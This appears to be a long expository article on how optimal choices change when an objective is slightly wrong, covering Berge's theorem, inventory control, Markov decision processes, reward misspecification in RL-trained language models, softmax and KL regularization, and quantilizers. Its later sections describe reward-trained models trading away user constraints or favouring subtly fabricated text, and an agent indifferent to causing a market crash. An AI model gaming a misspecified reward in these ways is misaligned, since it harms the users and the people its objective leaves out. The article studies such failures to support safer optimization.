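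This behaviour can arise when the objective scores each option by its worst outcome, as it might for a cautious planner or a player whose opponent moves second. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky build a game in which the payoff is continuous and each player's problem meets the usual conditions for unbounded options, yet the first player's worst-case score is the function above. In this game, the opponent's available replies change as the first player's option goes to infinity. The breakdown cannot occur if those replies do not depend on the first player's option, or if the first player's option sets are compact and upper hemicontinuous.

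### A maximum theorem for unbounded options

The theorem that Feinberg and colleagues published in 2013 replaces compact option sets with a condition on the whole family of objectives. They state it for minimization and call the condition K-inf-compactness. For maximization, the mirror image is K-sup-compactness. Where distances are defined, the objective f has this property if two things hold:

- f is upper semicontinuous on the available pairs of parameter and option;
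- whenever θₙ converges to θ₀ and available options xₙ have scores f(xₙ, θₙ) that stay above some fixed number, a subsequence of the xₙ converges to an option available at θ₀.

If f is also lower semicontinuous on these pairs, and the option sets are non-empty and lower hemicontinuous, then all the conclusions of Berge's theorem follow. The optimal value is continuous, and the optimal-choice sets are non-empty, compact and upper hemicontinuous. The option sets need not be compact or upper hemicontinuous.

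This proof differs from Berge's only in why a convergent subsequence of high-scoring options exists. Both proofs use that subsequence to rule out an upward jump in the maximum value. Berge's relies on compact option sets, whereas here the subsequence exists because the scores of those options stay above a fixed number. Low-scoring options can be unbounded because the proof doesn't use a limit of them.

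Berge's theorem is a special case because, under its conditions, every sequence of available options has a suitable subsequence, whatever the scores. The counterexample of Luque-Vásquez and Hernández-Lerma does not satisfy the new condition because, with θₙ = 1/n and xₙ = n, the scores are all 0 but no subsequence of 1, 2, 3, … converges.

The condition concerns convergent sequences of parameters, so the good options for all parameters need not lie in one bounded set. For the score −|x − θ| on the real line, the best option is θ, which can be anywhere. But when θ stays within a bounded range, so do the options that score at least −1, and the condition holds.

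The set of optimal choices can still lose members suddenly. In an example from the 2012 paper by Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zadoianchuk, the parameter θ is at least 0, the options are all real numbers x ≤ θ, and the score is −|min{θ, x + 1}|. The optimal value is 0 for every θ. At θ = 0, every option from −1 to 0 is optimal, but at any positive θ only −1 is. The condition that replaces compactness holds, so this is the same failure of lower hemicontinuity that occurs on bounded option sets.

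K-sup-compactness, the condition in the 2013 theorem, restricts options at every score level, although only those near the top matter. Feinberg and Kasyanov compare it with a condition due to Bonnans and Shapiro. For a fixed closed option set and a jointly continuous objective, Bonnans and Shapiro's condition holds if, for some level λ and every θ near θ₀, the options scoring at least λ form a non-empty set inside one common compact set. The score −min{|x − θ|, 1} on the real line meets this condition because the options scoring at least −1/2 all lie within 1/2 of θ. It is not K-sup-compact, because every real number scores at least −1. In infinite-dimensional spaces, some problems satisfy K-sup-compactness but not Bonnans and Shapiro's condition, and Feinberg and Kasyanov prove a theorem that covers both.

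Under Bonnans and Shapiro's condition, a small uniform error keeps the choice close to the true optimum as well as keeping the loss small. For example, the options that score at least 0.5 under U(x) = 2x/(1 + x²) lie between 0.27 and 3.73. If a continuous V is within 0.1 of U on the whole half-line, every option that scores at least 0.6 under V lies in the same interval, and x = 1 is one of them. V can therefore be maximized over this compact interval alone, and the choice approaches 1 as the uniform error shrinks. The example with whole numbers cannot be reduced to a compact set in this way, because the options with true scores above 1 − η include every n greater than 1/η.

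### Ordering stock without a limit

These results apply to inventory control. A shop checks its stock at the end of each day and decides how much to order. Models often put no upper limit on the order, so the option set is the half-line. In *Optimality Conditions for Inventory Control*, Feinberg (2016) considers a cost made up of a fixed fee for placing any order, a price per unit, and an expected cost of leftover stock or unfilled demand. This cost grows without limit if the order, the stock or the backlog of unfilled demand does, so very large orders cannot be best.

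Suppose the shop has no stock and considers only tomorrow's costs. The fee is 12, the price is 2 per unit, and demand is certain to be 10. Each unit short costs 5 and each unit left over costs 1. Ordering nothing costs 50, while ordering x units costs at least 12 + 2x. No order above 19 units can be best, so the shop can restrict its choice to orders between 0 and 19 units.

If the shop orders at all, it should bring its stock up to 10, because each unit up to that level costs 2 and saves 5. With a stock of θ below 10, this costs 12 + 2(10 − θ), compared with 5(10 − θ) for not ordering, so ordering is cheaper when θ is below 6. At θ = 6, both cost 20, and the best order drops from 4 units to none while the lowest cost changes continuously. This is an (s, S) policy, which restores stock to a level S whenever it falls below a level s. The fixed fee makes the cost discontinuous at an order of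 zero. But the cost is still lower semicontinuous, because ordering nothing costs less than the limit of ever smaller orders. Lower semicontinuity is the part of continuity needed to guarantee that a cost-minimizing option exists.

This reasoning yields a target level S only if the cost of a backlog grows fast enough. If a unit costs 10 to buy and a unit short costs only 4, lowering the target by one unit saves 10 and adds 4. The calculated cost then keeps falling without limit as the target is lowered, so no best target exists. The shop still has a best action because it cannot order a negative amount, and that action is to order nothing. Feinberg shows that (s, S) policies are optimal if each further unit of backlog eventually costs more per day than its purchase price. They can also be optimal with a lower backlog cost if the shop gives enough weight to later days, since an unfilled order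 costs another 4 on each of those days.

An upper limit on orders makes the option set compact, which helps guarantee that a best choice exists, but Feinberg notes that (s, S) policies may then no longer be optimal.

### Epi-convergence

Uniform closeness is more than the stability of best options requires. A deep, narrow dip in V, for example, may produce a large uniform error without affecting the maximum. Rockafellar and Wets (1997), in *Variational Analysis*, use a weaker notion called epi-convergence. It treats functions to be minimized and requires their epigraphs, the sets of points on or above their graphs, to converge. For maximization, one uses the points on or below the graph instead. A sequence of specified objectives Vₙ then converges to U if two conditions hold at every option x:

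- whenever options xₙ converge to x, the scores Vₙ(xₙ) do not stay above U(x) by any fixed positive amount, even along a subsequence;
- some options xₙ that converge to x have scores Vₙ(xₙ) that converge to U(x).

The two conditions restrict overestimates more than underestimates. Let U be zero on [0, 1], and let Vₙ equal U except for a triangular dip to −1 at x = 1/2, whose width shrinks to zero. The uniform error stays at 1, but both conditions hold because options just outside the dip score 0. A narrow upward spike, like those in the earlier table, violates the first condition. Continuous convergence, which Cotrina and colleagues require, excludes both dips and spikes.

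*Good and Bad Optimization Models* explains that if the objectives Vₙ epi-converge to U and a sequence of best options under Vₙ has a convergent subsequence, the limit of that subsequence is best under U. The same holds for options that are within some tolerance of best, provided the tolerance shrinks to zero. The functions need not be smooth or convex. But on an unbounded option set, there may be no convergent subsequence. For example, on the half-line x ≥ 0, the objectives Vₙ(x) = 2x/(1 + x²) + x/n epi-converge to U(x) = 2x/(1 + x²), but the options with high scores under Vₙ tend to infinity as n grows, so the guarantee does not apply.

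Optimal values need not converge either. *Simultaneous perturbed minimization of a convergent sequence of functions* (2023) refers to an example in Rockafellar and Wets's book that uses only piecewise linear convex functions on the line. For maximization, the earlier objectives that rise to 1 at x = k and then stay there also provide an example, since they converge to zero but their optimal values remain at 1. A further condition, called tightness, prevents this. According to *Set-Convergence and Its Application* (2020), tightness holds, for instance, if one bounded set contains a best option for every function in the sequence.

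Rockafellar and Wets also prove a theorem about both optimal values and optimal choices, which *Gradient-free optimization via integration* (2024) restates. For maximization in finite-dimensional space, let U be bounded above, let U and all the Vₙ be upper semicontinuous, and let the Vₙ converge to U in the sense above. Suppose also that the sequence is eventually level-bounded, meaning that for each score a there is one bounded set that, for every large enough n, contains all the options scoring at least a under Vₙ. Then the optimal values converge, and every limit of best options under the Vₙ is a best option under U.

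The objectives −(x − 1)² + x/n meet this condition, because the square outweighs the linear term beyond some distance that doesn't depend on n. The objectives 2x/(1 + x²) + x/n fail it, because their value is at least 1 whenever x ≥ n.

In infinite-dimensional spaces, the two conditions still ensure that the limit of any convergent sequence of best options is a best option. However, the set of all pairs of an objective and one of its best options may not be closed under the epi-topology, which defines closeness between objectives through their epigraphs. Beer and Kenderov (1988), in *On the ARG MIN multifunction for lower semicontinuous functions*, prove that this set is closed exactly when the option space is locally compact, meaning that every point has a compact neighbourhood. Ordinary finite-dimensional space is locally compact, but infinite-dimensional normed spaces are not. Closedness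 is a stronger property than the result for sequences because, in a general topology, sequences alone do not determine which sets are closed.

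## Agents that act over many steps

A shop that orders stock every day makes a series of linked choices, because today's order affects tomorrow's stock. Each option in such a problem is a whole policy, and its value depends on rewards that may continue forever. Small errors in the reward might therefore add up, and an endless future might make the set of policies non-compact, as happens when a set of options is unbounded.

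The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes a state s, picks an action a and receives a reward R(s, a). The process then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The value of a policy is the expected discounted total

E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …],

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. One can think of 1 − γ as the chance that the process ends at each step, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to an average length of 100 steps. Feinberg traces the model to Shapley's work on two-player games in which the players' moves change the state. If one player has only one possible action in every state, the game becomes a Markov decision process for the other.

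### A small error at every step

Suppose the specified reward differs from the true reward by at most ε for every state and action. Let U(π) be the value of policy π under the true reward and V(π) its value under the specified one. Then for every policy,

|U(π) − V(π)| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

The error in any policy's value is therefore at most ε/(1 − γ), so the earlier bounds apply with policies as the options. The optimal value moves by at most ε/(1 − γ), and an agent that follows a best policy for the specified reward loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

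The first bound also holds for each action separately. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the highest expected discounted total from state s when the first action is a. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, derives the bound from the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[max Q*(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. Let Δ be the largest gap between the optimal action values under the two rewards. The rewards in the equation differ by at most ε and the maxima by at most Δ. So Δ ≤ ε + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ ε/(1 − γ). Xu describes this as a standard result in dynamic programming.

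For ε = 0.001, the bounds are:

| γ | Change in optimal action values | Loss | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 2 | 0.002 |

The last column divides the loss by the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, which is 1/(1 − γ). This per-step loss is at most 2ε for every γ. No smaller bound holds in general, because the earlier two-option example, in which the chooser loses 2ε, can recur at every step.

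The per-step figure is reassuring when the agent can earn rewards at every step, since the total at stake then grows along with the loss, but less so when the agent earns a reward only once. Suppose completing a task earns a reward of 1 and ends the process, and the specified reward wrongly adds 0.002 for each step of waiting. Waiting forever then has a specified value of 0.002/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 when γ = 0.99 and 2 when γ = 0.999. The agent therefore completes the task at once when γ = 0.99, but when γ = 0.999 it never does and loses the whole true value of 1.

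It matters that the policy is exactly optimal for the specified reward. If we know only that each action value is wrong by at most Δ, the agent might lose 2Δ at every step, or 2Δ/(1 − γ) in total. Setting Δ = ε/(1 − γ) gives a bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)². For ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 20, while comparing whole policies gives a bound of 0.2.

When every episode ends within T steps, the bounds hold without discounting, with T in place of 1/(1 − γ). If the agent receives a single reward at the end, the error enters only once, so the loss is at most 2ε however long the episode is.

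### Why an endless future can still be compact

In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) consider an agent with finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. Its policy may depend on the whole history. They define the distance between two policies as e^(−T), where T is the first step at which the policies prescribe different actions after some history. Two policies that agree for the first thousand steps are therefore very close, even if they differ completely afterwards.

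Over any fixed number of steps, there are only finitely many ways to act, though the number can be enormous. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 2¹⁰²³ ways to act over ten steps, or roughly 10³⁰⁸. Because this number is finite, every sequence of policies has a convergent subsequence:

1. There are finitely many first actions, so infinitely many policies in the sequence share the same one. Keep those.
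2. Infinitely many of the remaining policies also agree at the second step, whatever the first observation was. Keep those, and continue in the same way for later steps.
3. Pick one policy from the first group, a later one from the second group, and so on. These policies agree on more and more steps, so they converge to the policy that follows the instructions on which they eventually agree.

The set of policies is therefore compact. Lattimore and Hutter prove this slightly differently, by showing that finitely many balls of any given radius cover the set and that the set contains all its limits.

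Discounting makes the value continuous on this set. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and two policies agree for the first t steps, their values differ by at most γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + … = γᵗ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and t = 1,000, this is about 0.004. The extreme value theorem then guarantees that a best policy exists.

Berge's theorem also applies, with the reward as the parameter, because the set of policies does not depend on the reward. For any number of steps t, if the change in the reward is uniformly small enough, every new best policy agrees with some old best policy for the first t steps. As with single choices, other old best policies may no longer be best.

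If there are infinitely many actions, a best policy may not exist even for one step, as in the earlier problem of maximizing x on the open interval (0, 1). Feinberg gives two conditions under which a best policy exists even when the action set is unbounded, as it is for a shop with no limit on orders. The first is that the one-step cost is K-inf-compact, which is the condition from the maximum theorem for unbounded options. The second is that the probabilities of the next state vary continuously with the current state and action, meaning that the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state also varies continuously with them.

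### A reward that improves with waiting

Without discounting, a best policy may not exist even when the set of policies is compact. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 − 1/n for stopping at step n and 0 for never stopping. Stopping one step later always gives a higher reward, so no policy reaches the optimal value of 1. Stopping at step 1,000 comes within 0.001 of it.

The policies "stop at step n" converge to "never stop", because they agree with it for the first n − 1 steps. Their values converge to 1, but the value of never stopping is 0, so continuity fails. On the half-line, compactness fails instead, because a sequence of ever more distant options has no limit.

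*General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), a later version of the paper, rules out this example by requiring the expected reward still to come after step t to shrink to zero as t grows, uniformly over all policies. The stopping example fails this condition because, however large t is, some policy has an expected reward close to 1 after step t. The 2011 version required the late rewards to vanish only for each policy separately. The stopping example meets that weaker condition, because each policy either stops at some fixed step or never receives anything, so the condition does not guarantee that a best policy exists.

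With bounded rewards and any γ below 1, the uniform condition always holds. Suppose that discounting reduces the payment for stopping at step n to γⁿ(1 − 1/n). For n ≥ 2, waiting from step n to step n + 1 multiplies the value by

γn²/(n² − 1).

This factor exceeds 1 exactly when n² < 1/(1 − γ), so the agent should wait until n is at least 1/√(1 − γ).

| γ | Best step | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|
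| 0.9 | 4 | 0.492 |
| 0.99 | 10 or 11 | 0.814 |
| 0.999 | 32 | 0.938 |
| 0.9999 | 100 or 101 | 0.980 |

At γ = 0.99, stopping at step 10 and stopping at step 11 are tied for best. If γ is slightly smaller, step 10 is the only best choice, and if it is slightly larger, step 11 is. As γ approaches 1, the best stopping step goes to infinity and the optimal value approaches 1, which is the correct optimal value without discounting. But the best policies converge to never stopping, which earns zero reward.

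This matters for problems that judge a policy by its average cost or reward per step over infinitely many steps. Feinberg explains that these problems need stronger conditions than discounted problems do, and that proofs usually start with optimal policies for discounted problems and let the discount factor approach 1. In the stopping example, every policy has a long-run average of zero because a single payment is spread over infinitely many steps.

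### Plans that the agent keeps postponing

An agent that ignores the distant future can still wait forever. In Lattimore and Hutter's version of the stopping problem, the reward for stopping is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. One of their agents gives full weight to rewards at the current and next steps and none to later rewards. At the first step, it plans to stop at the second, where the reward is larger. At the second step, it plans to stop at the third. It never stops and receives nothing, although each plan is best under the weights the agent uses when making it.

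Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when the weights it later gives to future rewards are proportional to the weights it originally gave them. If the weight on a reward depends only on how far away the reward is, the agent keeps to its plans only if that weight is proportional to γᵗ for a delay of t steps.

They also bound the loss when the weights change slightly, for example through rounding. Suppose the weights used at any two times differ by at most 0.0001, summed over all future steps, and almost no value remains after 100 steps. Then the loss, measured by the original weights, is at most about 0.01. They construct an environment where the loss comes close to this bound, so small changes in the weights can add up, as small errors in the reward can.

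### How ties make the policy jump

Even when a best policy exists, a slight change in the reward may change it abruptly. Xu, a researcher at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, applies Berge's theorem to language models trained by reinforcement learning. Here the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the model itself. Because the vocabulary is finite and texts have a maximum length, the states and actions form finite sets, which are compact, and any reward function on them is continuous.

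Xu first uses the bound ε/(1 − γ) on the change in optimal action values, then applies Berge's theorem to show that the set of best actions in each state is non-empty, compact and upper hemicontinuous in the reward. If every state has only one best action for every reward near R₀, the action the policy picks in each state varies continuously with the reward at R₀.

The earlier argument about unique best options shows that uniqueness at R₀ alone is enough. With finitely many states and actions, a small enough change in the reward leaves the policy exactly as it was. If the best action leads every alternative by at least g in every state, an error of ε reduces that lead by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The policy therefore stays the same if

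ε < g(1 − γ)/2.

For g = 0.1, this means an error below 0.0005 when γ = 0.99 and below 0.00005 when γ = 0.999. The smallest lead in any state sets the limit, and that lead may be tiny in a language with many near-synonyms.

Now suppose that a₁ and a₂ tie for best in state s₀ under the reward R, perhaps with finitely many other actions, and that the policy picks a₁. Xu proves that an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make a₂ the only best action there. Changing the reward in one state can affect values in many others, so the proof changes the action values first and then finds a reward that produces them:

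1. Choose a continuous function φ(s, a) between 0 and 1 that equals 1 at (s₀, a₂) and 0 at every other best action in s₀. For a small δ > 0, let Q′ = Q* + δφ. Under Q′, a₂ is the only best action in s₀.
2. Define a new reward by R′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − γE[max Q′(s′, a′)]. This is the Bellman equation rearranged. The equation has only one solution for each reward, so Q′ gives the optimal action values for R′.
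3. The first term in the formula for R′ differs from the corresponding term for R by at most δ, and the second by at most γδ. So R′ is within (1 + γ)δ of R.

As δ shrinks to zero, R′ converges to R. The policy must pick a₂ for every positive δ but picks a₁ under R itself, so it jumps. Randomizing equally among m tied actions does not remove the jump, because the probability of a₂ still goes from 1/m to 1 as soon as δ is positive. Xu also shows that softmax policies do not jump in this way.

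The jump itself loses little value under R, because the two actions are equally good there. By the general bound, a best policy for R′ loses at most 2(1 + γ)δ/(1 − γ) under R, which shrinks to zero with δ. A small change can therefore do serious harm only if R leaves out something important.

Xu models this by writing the true reward as the training reward plus a missing part. Suppose the training reward counts only whether an answer is correct, while the user also wants a particular format. Correct answers with and without that format may tie, and a tiny change in the reward can then decide whether the user gets the format. The training value barely changes, but the user can lose the format's full value. A small bonus for the right format can break the tie and make correct answers in that format the only best choice.

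Some of the ties Xu describes hold only when there is almost no discounting. Xu treats short and long correct answers as equally good under a reward for correctness alone. But if the reward comes at the end and the discount factor γ is 0.999, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.90 after 100 tokens and 0.37 after 1,000, so the shorter answer is better.

### The evidence from language models

Most of Xu's evidence comes from reinterpreting other people's experiments. Fu and colleagues trained language models on reasoning problems with a reward for correct answers. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved its accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems from 13.6 to 28.4 percent, but the share of its answers that met all the user's constraints fell from 16.0 to 10.5 percent. Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback raised evaluators' ratings by 9.4 points while a measure of correctness fell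 by 1.8. Both results fit the idea of a missing reward. However, the experiments compared models before and after training, not models trained on two slightly different rewards, so they do not test whether a small change in the reward causes a jump in behavior.

Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model to write answers of a requested length by subtracting 0.0003 from the reward for each token above or below the target. Xu presents this penalty as a tie-breaker. The penalty is small when an answer is close to the target length, but missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

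Liang and colleagues changed the mixture of datasets used to train a single model for several kinds of task. Removing one dataset changed performance considerably on several tests. Xu acknowledges that it is unclear whether this is a small or a large change in the reward, and calls the evidence suggestive.

Xu's own experiment changes the reward directly. It starts from a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, which handles both text and images. The training prompts concern safety, human values or general tasks, and a separate reward model for each category scores the finished responses. Models 1 and 2 are trained on the same prompts in the same proportions, but Model 2 has what Xu calls a slightly modified safety reward model. Model 3 has the same reward models as Model 1, but its training data omit about 200 prompts that human annotators found hard to classify as unsafe or normal.

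Xu compares the three models on safety and human-value tests that differ from the training data. Both changes lead to large differences in performance, which Xu takes as strong evidence that policies are sensitive to small changes in the reward.

The experiment does not show how sensitive they are, because Xu does not state how much the two safety reward models' scores differ. The comparison also uses only one trained model for each condition. Xu notes that random sampling during training makes results vary between runs, so some of the difference between Model 1 and Model 2 may be due to chance. Repeated runs with each reward model would show how much the results vary by chance.

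The bound on the loss suggests another check, scoring both models with both sets of reward models. The reward models score only finished responses, so the error enters once per response. If the two sets differ by at most ε on every response, a best policy for one set loses at most 2ε under the other. (Training also penalizes departures from the starting model, so strictly the bound applies to the reward minus that penalty.) If ε is small and training comes close to the optimum, Model 2 must therefore score nearly as well as Model 1 on the training prompts, even under Model 1's reward. A large difference on the tests would then have to come from other prompts or from qualities the reward does not measure. Scoring the models both ways would help to distinguish this from a large change in the reward or incomplete training.

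The penalty has a weight of only 0.001, but it makes the best policy unique, so Xu's result about ties does not apply directly to this experiment. The policy could still change rapidly. Xu lists as a limitation that no systematic experiments have tested the theory's predictions.

The effect of a single reward error during learning can fade. *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two learning processes that use the same random numbers and are identical until one receives an altered reward in a single round. If the learning rate in round t is c/t, with c small enough, the expected difference between their policies shrinks to zero. In Xu's analysis, by contrast, the altered reward is permanent and the agent optimizes it fully.

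## Choice rules that change gradually with the objective

Choices jump because an exact maximizer switches completely to the runner-up as soon as a small change in the scores puts it in front. A chooser can make the switch more gradual by accepting options that are nearly best, or by picking at random with higher probabilities for higher-scoring options.

### Accepting options that are nearly best

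For some tolerance η > 0, let S(V) be the set of options x with V(x) > sup V − η, that is, the options that score strictly within η of the optimal value. Unlike the optimal-choice set, S is lower hemicontinuous in the objective. To see this, take any x₀ in S(U). It clears the threshold by some margin s > 0, so U(x₀) = sup U − η + s. If V has uniform error ε, then

V(x₀) ≥ U(x₀) − ε = sup U − η + s − ε ≥ sup V − η + s − 2ε.

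Once ε is below s/2, x₀ itself belongs to S(V). ∎

This also covers a jointly continuous objective f(x, θ) on a fixed compact option set, because the uniform error then shrinks to zero as θ approaches θ₀.

In the line example with η = 0.1, every point from −1 to 1 is acceptable when |θ| is below 0.05. At θ = 0.2, the acceptable points are those above 0.5. Changing θ from 0.01 to −0.01 moves the exact maximizer from 1 to −1 but does not change the acceptable set.

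The set can still change abruptly by gaining members. If two options score 1 and 0.9 and η = 0.1, the second just misses the threshold, and any rise in its score admits it. This cannot happen when the option set is convex and compact and the objectives are concave. Attouch and Wets proved that the near-optimal sets of convex problems move at most in proportion to the change in the problem. For a fixed option set, the proof is short. Let D be the largest distance between two options, and suppose U and V differ by at most ε at every option, with ε at most η/2. Take any x that scores within η of the best option x* under U, and move it a fraction 2ε/η of the way towards x*. By concavity, its shortfall under U drops to η − 2ε or less, and replacing U by V adds at most 2ε. The new point is therefore within η of the best under V and at most 2εD/η from x. With D = 2, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, that distance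 is 0.04. The factor 2D/η grows without limit as η shrinks to zero.

Tolerances also help when one person must anticipate another's choice. Suppose a leader picks a number θ from 0 to 1, a follower then picks x from −1 to 1 to maximize θx, and the leader receives x − θ. A cautious leader assumes that the follower breaks ties in the worst way for the leader. At θ = 0 the leader expects −1, but at any positive θ the follower picks 1 and the leader gets 1 − θ. No θ is best, because a smaller positive θ always gives the leader more. If the leader instead prepares for any reply that brings the follower within η of the maximum payoff, the leader's worst case is 1 − η/θ − θ for θ above η/2, and θ = √η is the best choice. With η = 0.01, the leader picks 0.1 and is guaranteed 0.8. As η shrinks, the guaranteed payoff approaches 1. Lignola and Morgan, in *Inner Regularizations and Viscosity Solutions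 for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems*, use regularized versions of the follower's solution set to define solutions for problems of this type.

A chooser who accepts a whole set must still pick one member of it, and that pick may have to jump as the objective changes. Topalova and Zlateva (2024), in *Generic continuity of the perturbed minima of certain parametric optimization problems*, give an example with options from 0 to 1. In its maximization form, the score has a peak of height 1 − p at x = 0 and a peak of height p at x = 1, and is zero between 1/3 and 2/3. The higher peak is always at least 1/2, so for η below 1/2 no option in the middle third is ever acceptable. As p goes from 0 to 1, the acceptable options move from the left third to the right third, so any rule for picking one of them must jump across the middle.

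The tolerance lets the chooser switch peaks at any p where |1 − 2p| is below η, because both peaks are acceptable there. Topalova and Zlateva prove a general result of this kind. If the family of objectives satisfies a continuity condition, then for any tolerance the chooser can select near-optimal options that vary continuously over a generic set of parameters, and that set can include any countable dense set fixed in advance.

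### Softmax

Randomizing makes it possible to cross such a gap, because probability can move from left to right without ever falling on the middle. Suppose there are n options with scores v₁, …, vₙ, and the chooser picks option i with probability pᵢ. The entropy of the choice,

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

is zero when one option is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when all are equally likely. (Logarithms here are natural.) Let the chooser maximize the expected score plus α times the entropy, for some temperature α > 0.

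The solution is softmax. Write Z = Σ exp(vᵢ/α) and qᵢ = exp(vᵢ/α)/Z, so that vᵢ = α log qᵢ + α log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

Σ pᵢvᵢ + αH(p) = α log Z − α Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The last sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative and is zero only when p = q, so q is the only maximizer.

This rule still maximizes exactly, and Berge's theorem still applies to it. The chooser now selects a probability distribution over the options rather than a single option. These distributions form a compact convex set, and the entropy term guarantees that one is uniquely best, so the best distribution varies continuously with the scores.

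Suppose three options score 1.00, 0.99 and 0, and α = 0.1. Softmax picks the first with probability 0.525, the second with probability 0.475 and the third about twice in 100,000 choices. If the first option's score falls to 0.98, its probability falls to 0.475, while the exact maximizer switches from the first option to the second.

Xu bounds how far the probabilities can move in a Markov decision process with finitely many actions when the agent receives the entropy bonus at every step. If the reward changes by at most ε, the total variation distance between the old and new action probabilities in any state, meaning the largest change in the probability of any group of actions, is at most

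ε/(2α(1 − γ)).

The earlier bound of ε/(1 − γ) on the change in action values still holds, because α log Σ exp(Q/α), which replaces the maximum of Q in the Bellman equation, also changes by no more than Q does. The softmax probabilities change by at most 1/(2α) times that bound. The same bound holds for a model trained on several reward functions if the weights combining them in each state stay fixed, with ε now the largest change in any of the reward functions.

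For a single choice, γ is zero. The example above changes one score by 0.02, which gives a bound of 0.1. But adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the change is equivalent to lowering the first score by 0.01 and raising the others by 0.01. The bound is then 0.05, almost exactly the actual movement. Over many steps the bound can be much weaker. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it allows a change of 0.001 in the reward to move the probabilities in a state by as much as 0.5.

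### What the randomness costs

Softmax sometimes picks worse options on purpose. Putting all the probability on the best option would give an objective of max v with no entropy, and softmax does at least as well. Its entropy is at most log n, so its expected score is at least

max v − α log n.

In the three-option example, this bound is 0.11, though the actual shortfall is 0.005. If the scores come from a specified objective V within ε of U, the expected loss is at most 2ε + α log n.

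For a single choice, the probabilities move by at most ε/(2α), and the loss in the objective is at most α log n. The product of these bounds, ½ε log n, does not depend on α, so changing α to halve one bound doubles the other. According to Xu, a language model may therefore become less decisive and give noticeable probability to subtly flawed or fabricated text that scores almost as well as the best.

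Softmax can lose much of the achievable score when there are many options. If one option scores 1, all others score 0, and α = 0.1, softmax picks the best option with probability 0.96 among 1,000 options but only 0.02 among a million, because the many poor options together outweigh the good one. Language models choose among far more options. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so log n is about 1,082, and even α = 0.001 gives a bound of 1.08 on the loss. This bound exceeds the difference between a right answer that scores 1 and a wrong answer that scores 0.

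The probabilities also depend on how many times each option appears on the menu. If the menu in the three-option example contains ten copies of the second option, the first option's probability drops from 0.525 to 0.10, although no score has changed.

On an unbounded option set, a softmax distribution may not exist. With a continuum of options, the rule uses a density proportional to exp(V(x)/α), whose integral must be finite. For V(x) = 2x/(1 + x²) on the half-line, exp(V(x)/α) approaches 1 as x grows, so the integral is infinite. Cutting the range off at a million gives a valid distribution, but with α = 0.1, even with no error in the objective, it puts about 98 percent of the probability on options above 100, where the score is below 0.02.

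Coercivity does not guarantee that the distribution exists. The score −log(1 + x) falls without limit as x grows, and its best option is 0. With α = 1, the density would be proportional to 1/(1 + x), whose integral is infinite, so there is no such distribution. With α = 1/2, the density is proportional to 1/(1 + x)², and the distribution exists.

### Staying close to a reference behaviour

A reference distribution p₀, such as the way people usually act or the outputs of a language model before reinforcement learning, can take the place of the equal treatment of all options. The chooser maximizes expected score minus β times the KL divergence from p₀. The derivation above then gives probabilities proportional to

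p₀(x) exp(V(x)/β).

If p₀ is uniform over n options, this rule is ordinary softmax with temperature β. Duplicating an option no longer matters if the copies split the original's reference probability. The expected loss in score from a single choice is now at most β log(1/p₀(x*)), where x* has the highest score, because choosing x* with certainty has exactly that penalty. Including many options that the reference almost never picks does not increase this bound.

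The limit on how far the probabilities move is the same as for softmax, with β in place of α. Xu calls this penalty the most common form of regularization for language models. It preserves what the model learned before reinforcement learning, and among tied policies it favours the one closest to the original. But if a whole response is treated as a single choice and β is 0.001, as in Xu's experiment, the bound allows behaviour to change completely once the reward changes by 0.002.

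A limit on KL divergence also gives weak protection against rare events. Suppose the reference behaviour causes a disaster once in a million choices. A limit of 1 allows that probability to rise to about 9.5 percent, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits the ratio itself. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it for a 2016 workshop. In the abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor gives the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market and that doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

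The quantilizer ranks the options by V, keeps the top ones whose total probability under the reference distribution p₀ is 1/k, and draws from those in proportion to p₀. With k = 100, it draws from the top 1 percent of the reference distribution, as ranked by V.

No option's probability can rise by more than a factor of k. So for any cost c(x) that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ k × expected cost under p₀.

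Nobody needs to know c or include it in V. If ordinary trading strategies cause a crash once in a million times, a quantilizer with k = 100 causes one at most once in 10,000. An exact maximizer causes a crash every time if the most profitable strategy involves one. This quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference p₀ is log 100, or about 4.6, which is larger than that of the rule that raised the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to 9.5 percent.

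No other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher expected V. A rule that keeps every possible cost within k times its reference level must give each option x a probability of at most k times p₀(x), since the cost could be 1 at x and 0 elsewhere. The quantilizer maximizes expected V under these limits by giving the top-ranked options as much probability as the limits allow.

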